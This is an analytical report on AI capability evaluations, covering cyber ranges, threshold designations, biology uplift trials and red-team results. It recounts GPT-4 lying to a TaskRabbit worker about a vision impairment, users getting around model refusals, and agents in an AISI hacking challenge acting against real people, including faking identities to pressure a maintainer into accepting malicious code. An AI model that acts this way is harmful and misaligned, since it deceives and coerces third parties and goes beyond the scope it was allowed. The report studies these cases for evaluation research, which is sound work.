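As the model gets more reliable, the average number of steps it completes rises fairly steadily, while its chance of finishing goes from almost zero to more than 50%. A model that averages 16 steps is much closer to finishing than one that stops at step 3, though not necessarily halfway there, because real steps differ in difficulty.

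Counts of completed runs also give imprecise estimates of success rates. The exact 95 percent interval is 6.7 to 65.2 percent for 3 successes in 10 runs and 26.2 to 87.8 percent for 6 in 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37 percent of the time. The later version probably was better, but the stronger evidence for this comes from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version had never finished.

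How much information pass-fail reporting loses depends on how far the pass threshold is from the model's average progress. Suppose that progress varies from run to run along a bell curve with a known spread, and that evaluators want to estimate the average. If the threshold is at the average, 10 runs recorded only as pass or fail give as much information as about 6.4 runs with full scores. If the threshold is two standard deviations above the average, they give only as much as about 1.3. Pass-fail reporting therefore loses most of the information while the model is still well short of the threshold, which is when people would most want a warning.

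A pass-fail result can also mislead readers about why a model failed. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed, AISI noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. Because the model hadn't reached the industrial systems, its failure was almost no evidence about its skill with them.

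Averages can also hide how good the best attempts were. On the harder DNA task, Beam averaged 27.9 percent across attempts, which put it in eleventh place. It rose to fifth, with 51.6 percent, when only the best of three attempts at each sequence counted. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two figures by publishing the score of every run.

### What finishing the attack shows

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone has given it access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. A model could therefore finish The Last Ones and still fail against a company that monitors its network.

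*Sovereign by necessity* reports that by August 2026, the ability to break into a weakly defended business network from start to finish was no longer confined to a few closed models. As with the VCT, completing the network attack had become less informative about any one new model. The background risk was also higher because attackers had more models to choose from. Scores on AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks are near the maximum too. Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens.

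Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude in the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that tests probably now need human or automated defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They acknowledge that such tests cost much more and depend on the defenders' skill. If a model failed, it might be weak or the defenders might be unusually good, so evaluators would have to measure the defenders' skill too. AISI is building networks with active monitoring and real-time response to incidents.

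### How developers turn scores into levels

Most capability thresholds describe what a model could help someone do, so staff have to judge which description the test results fit. OpenAI's "High" level covers capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its "Critical" level covers those that could create new ones. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Google DeepMind also uses the lower alert thresholds that Barrett and colleagues criticised.

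A level doesn't show how much the models that share it differ. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High for cybersecurity and for biology and chemistry, though they range from Sol, the flagship, to Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

Models with similar scores can also receive different ratings. Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only VCT questions and beat the expert reference on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, yet Reflection AI rates its biological risk as "Limited". GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54 percent on the VCT, and OpenAI treats it as High. Both companies had other evidence, including Beam's weaker results on the DNA tasks and a small trial with novices, but they also define their labels differently. OpenAI's level describes what the model can do, while Reflection AI's rating means the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attack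 and defence, or expand the threats, compared with similar open-weight models.

Reflection AI's approach is sensible for estimating the effect of a single release. If attackers can already download GLM-5.2, withholding Beam may prevent very little harm. In the formula for risk, the existing models have raised R0, so the difference between R1 and R0 is small. But if ten developers in turn each release a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report an immaterial change, even though the best freely available model improves a great deal. A rating of "Limited" is therefore not evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities or that the total risk is low.

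### What "cannot be ruled out" tells an outsider

Developers sometimes treat a model as having crossed a threshold because they can't rule out that it has. This is often a good policy. By the same reasoning as Kaur's release rule, a developer that considers a missed danger 50 times as bad as unnecessary safeguards should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 2 percent. When the developer announces that it is treating a model this way, outsiders can infer only that its estimate is above about 2 percent, which could mean 3 percent or 90 percent.

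How much an outsider should update depends on how often the developer would give the same designation to a model that lacks the capability. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent probability that a model has the capability, and the developer would give the designation to 95 percent of capable models. If the developer would also give it to 10 percent of models without the capability, the designation raises the reader's probability to 70 percent. If a more cautious developer would give it to 60 percent of them, the probability rises only to 28 percent. With the cautious developer, the absence of a designation is more informative, since it lowers the probability from 20 to 3 percent.

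The designation also changes the risk it describes, because it triggers safeguards. A model just above the threshold with strong safeguards may pose less risk than one just below it with weak safeguards. An outsider therefore needs separate evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI describes the safeguards for GPT-5.6 as its most robust yet. After the limited release, SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biological prompts, while the best systems refuse more than 90 percent. That result is more useful for estimating R1 than the "High" designation, though it doesn't show how much harm the answers it did give could do.

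### The complaint that reports don't support their conclusions

Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, accuses OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of asserting that their models lack dangerous capabilities without explaining how the results support this. He says they rarely state what score would worry them or change their minds, and often leave out comparisons with humans. He also criticises how they elicit capabilities, for example by withholding useful tools or allowing only one attempt, and notes that outside evaluators sometimes got better performance. He adds that nobody has the job of checking how the companies interpret their results, and that companies sometimes change or drop their standards without explanation.

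The complaint about missing explanations is hard to answer, because a developer that reached a conclusion must have had a reason and could write it down. Developers have a better reason to withhold the test questions, since publishing them could spread hazardous information or put the answers into the training data of later models. But a developer can show the questions only to governments and other trusted evaluators and still publish the scores and its reasoning.

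Part of the complaint has become less relevant now that OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology and cybersecurity, because its tests no longer need to show that those capabilities are absent. The complaint still applies to OpenAI's claim that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches High in AI self-improvement, since readers need to be able to check that negative finding. It also applies to claims that safeguards are good enough.

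### The case for thresholds

Thresholds lose information, but setting one commits a developer to a response before it knows which model will be affected or how much a delay will cost. Without a threshold, staff can say that the latest increase in scores is small and that they will reconsider at the next one, and a deadline makes this more tempting. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists motivated reasoning as a barrier to good testing, with people dismissing early warnings as false positives and putting their effort into justifying the dismissal.

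A threshold is only useful if tests detect that a model has crossed it, and Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how late the detection might be. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A set of tests has a detection rate r at each level, and the estimate of a model's danger is the highest level at which any test detects it. If r is constant, the probability that the tests detect nothing between the threshold and the model's true level is

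exp(−r × distance between the threshold and the true level)

The estimate therefore trails the truth, by about 1/r levels on average. In their examples the threshold is at level 5 and models gain one level per time step. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Rate up to level 6 | Rate above level 6 | Chance of still missing the crossing at level 10 | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
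| 2 | 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 steps |

Weak tests work tolerably well if they cover the whole scale, because if one test misses a model's capability, another will probably detect it as the model improves. They work less well when tests are sparse above the threshold. If the threshold itself lies in the sparsely tested region, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 percent with either set of tests. A saturated benchmark creates this gap because it has no questions or tasks left that could detect further progress.

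If evaluators put all their effort into hard tests, developers would see little sign of danger until a model was already above the threshold, and would have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also find that good coverage takes more resources after a late start, because evaluators have to build more tests in less time.

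The numbers in the table are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered real evaluations by the AI testing organisations Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that they couldn't yet infer detection rates from them. They also assumed no false positives. That is reasonable when an evaluation tests a narrow skill, such as completing a simulated attack, but not when a VCT score is used to infer that an AI model could guide a novice.

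In the mathematical model, each test also either detects a danger or doesn't, which leaves out the warning that partial scores can give. Developers can keep that warning and still commit in advance by setting the threshold on a graded score. A rule requiring new safeguards once a model completed half the steps in The Last Ones on average would have applied to Claude Opus 4.6, before any model had finished the attack. Toxicologists have moved similarly from looking for a dose with no observed effect to fitting a curve through the responses at every dose. Published graded scores would also let forecasters say beforehand how much a given result should change their estimates.

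## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

The risk of misuse depends on what a person could do with a model's help. Uplift trials measure this directly, whereas benchmarks test the model alone. Participants are randomly assigned to work with or without the model, so apart from chance, the two groups differ only in their access to it.

### Two small trials in 2024

OpenAI ran an early trial with 50 doctoral-level biologists and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and some could also use a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards. They answered questions about creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than biologists with only the internet, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than other students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

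In the same year, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan biological attacks. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than plans made with the internet alone, and plans made with another scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. These participants used the public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

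*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that controlled studies of this kind have found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to what the internet already offers. That is accurate, but trials this small were very unlikely to find more. If OpenAI split its biologists evenly, it compared two groups of 25. A comparison of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. The trials are therefore some evidence against a dramatic effect but very little against a moderate one. They also assessed only what participants wrote, without testing whether they could make a plan work.

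### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An internet group of 76 people could use search engines, videos and textbooks, but not AI. A model group of 77 could use the same resources plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which group they were in.

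The tasks used harmless materials to imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and to produce a virus that can't replicate by itself. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

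The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the model group did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent). Active Site gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Model group | Internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
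| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues didn't correct for testing four tasks, arguing that each measures a different skill. Neither result would meet the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction requires. But the model group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, so the models likely helped somewhat with cell culture.

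The model group also got further on tasks it didn't finish. It did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, all except the last step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 out of 22 independent results would be, because the same people took part throughout and anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps gives a probability of between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

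After the results were in, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that access to the models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at about 86 percent.

### How much the trial should lower a risk estimate

The trial had less statistical power than its designers intended. They had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. With about 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90 percent chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, so there were only nine completions to compare.

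Hong and colleagues calculate that, given the low success rate in the internet group, the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The remaining calculations in this part are not in their paper but use their counts. Suppose AI raised the true success rate from 6.6 percent to 16.6 percent, more than doubling the number of novices who succeeded. The usual normal approximation gives a 61 percent chance that the trial would find a significant result. Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used because successes were so rare, is stricter and gives about 53 percent.

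It doesn't follow that the result says little about a 10-point rise. Statistical power is an average over all the results a trial could have had, including narrow misses. The actual result wasn't a narrow miss, because the model group did slightly worse. A likelihood ratio uses the actual counts. If the success rates are p without AI and q with it, the probability of the observed results is proportional to

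p^5 × (1 − p)^71 × q^4 × (1 − q)^73

Two claims about the effect can be compared by finding this expression's largest value under each claim and dividing one maximum by the other. If AI has no effect, p and q are equal, and the expression is largest when both are 5.9 percent. If AI adds 10 percentage points, the expression is largest at 3.9 percent without AI and 13.9 percent with it. The first maximum is 38 times the second.

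| Supposed effect of AI on the success rate | Best-fitting rates, without and with AI | Likelihood ratio in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies it by 1.4 | 4.9% and 6.8% | 1.4 |
| Doubles it | 3.9% and 7.8% | 2.6 |
| Multiplies it by 4 | 2.3% and 9.1% | 18 |
| Adds 10 points | 3.9% and 13.9% | 38 |
| Adds 21.6 points, as the designers expected | 3.2% and 24.8% | more than 100,000 |

Someone who began with even odds between no effect and a 10-point rise should now give the rise a probability of less than 3 percent. If the alternative to no effect was a doubling, they should still give it 28 percent. The trial is overwhelming evidence against the effect its designers planned for, strong evidence against a 10-point rise, and weak evidence against a doubling. It can't distinguish a 1.4-fold improvement from none. People who say that the trial found no uplift, or that it was too small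 to show anything, are ignoring part of the table.

Much of the remaining uncertainty is about how often novices succeed without AI. The table uses the starting rate that best fits each claim, and a doubling fits fairly well only if that rate is about 3.9 percent. If researchers knew the rate was 6.6 percent, the same 4 successes in the model group would be 13 times as likely under no effect as under a doubling. In his write-up of the trial's lessons for METR, Righetti, one of its senior authors, counts a baseline for novices among its main contributions, because people had disagreed about it so much.

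The toy calculation about 1,000 would-be attackers gives a rough idea of how the trial affects a risk estimate. It assumed that AI multiplied the chance that someone had the necessary capability by five, and the expected number of uncontained attacks rose from 0.2 to 0.6 if half of the attackers got AI's full help. With the pooled estimate of 1.4 instead of five, the number rises only to 0.24, and with the upper limit of 2.62, to about 0.36. Someone who had assumed a fivefold effect should therefore have lowered their risk estimate a lot after the trial, while someone who had assumed a 1.5-fold effect had little reason to change theirs.

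The trial covers only some of the steps between capability and harm. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, obtain restricted materials or set up a laboratory. They did the core tasks separately instead of making one product from start to finish, and the virus they made is generally easier to produce than influenza. A real attacker would probably succeed less than 6 percent of the time, with or without AI. But this doesn't show that the uplift from AI would also be smaller. A model might help a great deal with obtaining materials, or not at all, and the trial didn't test this.

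### What the transcripts revealed

Many people took the result as a sign that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) for SecureBio and RAND, tested this explanation by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

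They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. In its first step, which can be done entirely on a computer, participants had to work out which of 17 DNA fragments would combine into the required plasmids, and by what method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 went on to make the plasmids, so it looked as if the other 44 had failed because they lacked practical skill.

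But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of fragments in their last attempt, and another 4 used the wrong method. Those 31 people could not have succeeded, however good their manual skills were. Of the other 29, 12 succeeded. The success rate for the practical part was therefore as high as 41 percent, rather than the 21 percent that the original coding implied.

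Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models often gave incorrect advice and tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models frequently produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong reagents. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to request the right materials.

The models seem to have helped most with cell culture, which changes the usual account of where they help. Cell culture was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, since people have to keep the cells free of contamination and judge their health by eye. The model group had no advantage on DNA assembly, where a crucial decision required only reading sequences. A model that gives better advice about sequences could help people make that decision correctly without making them more skilled at the bench.

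According to Rodriguez and colleagues, this has already happened. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts, which matters for novices because they often don't know what information to include.

By a rough calculation, correct advice might have about doubled the number of people in the model group who completed DNA assembly. If all 60 people had used the right fragments and method, and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed it instead of 12. That is 32 percent of the model group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. If the number of people completing all three core tasks had risen in the same proportion, it would have gone from 4 to about 8, or 11 percent of the model group. This probably overestimates the effect of better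 advice on that one decision, because the people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. On the other hand, it assumes that newer models are no better at helping with anything else.

Even that improvement would be hard to confirm. A second trial of the same size would have less than a one in four chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 6.6 and 11 percent. If it found no significant difference, people might conclude that nothing had changed since 2025, even though AI had raised the number of successful novices by more than half.

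The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about current ones. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described such trials as future work. The transcript analysis can't replace a repeat, because it shows that the advice has improved but not that novices would follow it successfully. Still, anyone who lowered their risk estimate because of the trial should by now have raised it part of the way back.

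### Trials that found large effects

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Novices worked on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the most demanding ones. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors cites this trial.

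Four of the problem sets had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices were therefore not getting everything the models could offer, perhaps because they left details out of their questions or rejected correct answers.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the trial, gives the accuracies behind the 4.16 figure as 5 percent without AI and 17 percent with it. These rounded figures are rough at best, since their ratio is 3.4 rather than 4.16. If they are about right, the novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. Those errors matter a great deal if a user needs a long series of correct answers, but little if one good idea is enough and the user can recognise it.

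Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused, despite the models' safeguards. Scale AI, which was involved in the research, argues that people easily recognise outright refusals and find ways around them. This is useful evidence about the safeguards between capability and harm, which Active Site's trial deliberately excluded. However, the evidence relies on participants' own reports, and novices may not be able to tell whether a model has given them the hazardous part of an answer or a harmless summary.

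Anthropic runs its own trials with trained biologists. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, it reported that people at doctoral level did 1.97 times as well on a written virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In a later trial, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists at doctoral level wrote protocols for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average and those without one 0.37, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged that even the best protocols were not fully workable.

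An average score on a plan doesn't convert easily into a chance of success. Suppose that a protocol has five essential parts, that one mistake ruins it, and that a plan gets each part right with a probability equal to its group's average score. With an average of 0.37, 0.7 percent of plans would work, and with an average of 0.64, 11 percent would. A 1.7-fold increase in the score would then mean a 15-fold increase in workable plans. But if every plan had the same fatal mistake in one part, because the models shared a misconception with the biologists, no plan in either group would work. Anthropic's finding that no plan was fully workable is therefore at least as important as the rise in the average.

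### Why the results differ

The difference between the two large trials with novices is unlikely to be due to chance. The interval for Active Site's pooled estimate ends at 2.62, and the interval for accuracy on the computer tasks starts at 2.63. The trials differed in at least three ways that could explain the gap.

The trials measured different things. Someone who answers half the questions in a set gets half the marks, while someone who completes two of the three core laboratory tasks gets none. Counting only the people who complete every task also misses help that doesn't extend to the hardest one. If a model makes people much better at keeping cells alive, but nearly everyone then fails at DNA assembly, the number who finish hardly changes. Partial scores showed signs of a benefit in the laboratory trial too.

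The tasks also differed in how easily a model could help. A novice can give the model an entire written problem and copy down its answer. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that the cells look wrong, describe or photograph them, and carry out the advice without introducing a new mistake. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, which suggests that for some skills they needed to watch someone doing the work.

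*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. OpenAI's 2024 trial found a larger gain in accuracy for biologists than for students, though neither gain was significant. In Active Site's trial, prior experience in biology didn't detectably change how much the models helped with cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. But nearly all the participants had very little experience, so the trial couldn't show much about people with a biology degree.

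Averaging these trials into one figure for uplift would be a mistake because they measure effects at different points in the chain from capability to harm. A large effect on written work is compatible with a small one in the laboratory. The computer trials are evidence about planning and design. By Anterola and colleagues' reasoning, help with those stages adds most for attackers who would otherwise fail at them.

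### Whether trials understate real effects

Righetti warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate how much AI helps people outside them, but he considers underestimation an important possibility for safety testing. A trial's result depends on both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, and many participants may be slow to learn to use it well. Other companies can also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial that begins soon after the model's release won't include them.

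The participants' own records only partly fit this. Over the eight weeks, people in the model group lost confidence that the models were helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The model group may have found out what the models couldn't do, or may never have learned to use them well. Those who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. If they had mainly lacked practice with the models, heavier use would probably have helped, although struggling participants may also have asked more questions.

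Other features of the trial probably made the success rates lower than a determined attacker's would be. Participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks. They were also fairly ordinary students, whereas the people who matter for risk may be unusually capable and persistent. If 1,000 people tried, most of the danger may come from the 20 most likely to succeed, and an average over 77 volunteers provides little evidence about them. However, Active Site switched off the safety classifiers that members of the public would normally face, which probably raised the success rates.

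The published interval around the 1.4-fold estimate covers only chance variation among similar participants using the same models in the same laboratory, so the uncertainty about uplift in the real world is wider. There is still no standard correction to multiply the estimate by. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

### Making later trials more informative

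Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that developers can run on every model. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't wait for a trial that lasts eight weeks and takes more than a year to organise. He accepts that a company might release a model and learn months later that it needed stronger safeguards. That may be tolerable for a model on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. The plan doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release.

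Righetti thinks cost is a smaller obstacle to these trials than finding people who can run them well. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. A benchmark can be reused, but Righetti points out that it loses much of its value once models beat the experts, which now tends to happen within months.

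The number of participants is harder to fix. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, a trial needs about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1,300 to detect a 1.4-fold improvement. No one is likely to put 2,600 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Researchers can get more information from fewer people by scoring each step, as Hong and colleagues did in their secondary analyses, or by allowing more time so that more people finish. They lose some realism, because harm depends on finishing, but a precise measure of progress may be more useful than a count of finishers that depends on one or two lucky participants.

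Researchers can also save effort by comparing one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours for an AI research task, making a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. But if researchers had already compared the older model with the internet alone, they could use this kind of comparison to update their result in days.

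Trials also need to include more experienced people, because they start with a better chance of success, so even a modest multiplier could add more successful attempts per person than a larger one would for novices. If AI raised a novice's chance from 1 to 2 percent and a trained biologist's from 20 to 30 percent, the biologist would gain ten percentage points and the novice only one, even though the novice's chance doubled. Active Site's trial tested only novices attempting established laboratory work, and Anthropic's trials with biologists tested only written plans. Nobody appears to have run a large laboratory trial with trained scientists. Righetti expects such trials to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at novel research is difficult to define, and the work may be hazardous.

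## Single red-team successes and measured success rates

Uplift trials average over many people, while red teams often report a single striking success. If a model does something dangerous and testers can reproduce it, the model is able to do it under at least those conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Later failures can't disprove that the model has the capability. If a model breaks into a server once and then fails 10,000 times, the failures show only that success is rare.

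Reproducing a success matters because a single one might come from a grading mistake, a leaked answer or help from the testers. Suppose a model has a 5 percent probability of having some capability. Half of capable models would succeed on a test, and 2 percent of incapable ones would appear to succeed because of problems like these. One success then raises the probability to 57 percent. A second raises it to 97 percent, provided that the same problem couldn't have caused both.

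Even a reproduced success doesn't show how often the model succeeds, what each attempt costs, how much the testers' expertise contributed, or whether a real attacker would find the same method. All of these affect how much harm the capability is likely to cause.

### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

The best-known red-team success came from the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, ARC Evals (later METR), and appeared in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 in March 2023. In Boing Boing's (2023) account, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

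ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* later described how much the testers had contributed. They told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also supplied a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with a $250 balance. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen. When a CAPTCHA blocked GPT-4 from logging in to the new account, it planned to delegate the puzzle to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that plan with the reasoning that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

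GPT-4 did come up with the lie on its own. But by the time it submitted the worker's last answer, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the run. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay, suggests that very few people who heard the story read this documentation.

It was reasonable for ARC Evals to help GPT-4, since the aim was to explore capabilities just beyond the reach of current models. The run is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie to keep a task going, but poor evidence that it could get past CAPTCHAs by itself, since it didn't reach its goal even with help. The account covers only one run, so we can't calculate a success rate from it.

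How much the researcher's help weakens the evidence depends on the threat. The help hardly matters for misuse, because a human scammer could also supply a debit card and a hint. But if the worry is a model acting alone, GPT-4 didn't show that it could take any of the steps the researcher took.

### Successes with a count and a cost

AISI reported a much more informative success in December 2026. It had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and expected no model released that year to break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The models received a goal and network access and had to find a route themselves,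 so an attacker wouldn't need a red team's expertise to find one.

The formula for a clean run also gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds. If 12 independent attempts all succeed, the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or 78 percent. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, but this result is harder to interpret because a rate based only on completed runs can be too high. If a model succeeded in 8 runs and ran out of time in 4 others, it would have succeeded in 100 percent of completed runs but 67 percent of all runs.

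These figures also apply only to the conditions of AISI's test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff responded to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

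### When a low success rate is enough

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of producing at least one success. At $168 per attempt, an attacker would spend an average of $16,800 to get one success. A criminal group could afford that, so a developer's report that a hacking attack works "only 1 percent of the time" is little reassurance.

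The same 1 percent success rate is much less useful in a laboratory. If each attempt takes three weeks, 100 attempts take almost six years. Someone with six months could make eight attempts and would have a 7.7 percent chance of at least one success.

The attacker also has to recognise a success, which is harder in virology than in hacking. Suppose a novice's test for the right virus is positive for every success but also for 5 percent of failures. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, only about one in six positive results is genuine.

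A failed attempt can also get the attacker caught. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and a 2 percent chance of getting the attacker caught, the chance of succeeding before being caught is at most one in three, no matter how many attempts the attacker is willing to make.

The formula can give the wrong answer when the 1 percent is an average over different tasks. If a model has a 1 percent chance on every task, 100 attempts at any one of them give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If it always succeeds on 1 task in 100 and never on the others, the chance for a randomly chosen task stays at 1 percent no matter how many attempts it makes. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by repeating each task several times and publishing the results for each one.

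### What models did without being asked

AISI has also measured how often models do dangerous things that nobody requested. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge by seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

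Ten out of 122 runs is 8.2 percent, but that average doesn't describe any of the main models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 of the runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35. Sol's two unsanctioned actions came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. The rates are about 21 percent for Mythos 5, 3 percent for Sol, and zero for the other five models, which had 44 runs combined.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. OpenAI points out that the agents also weren't explicitly told how they could use the open internet. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

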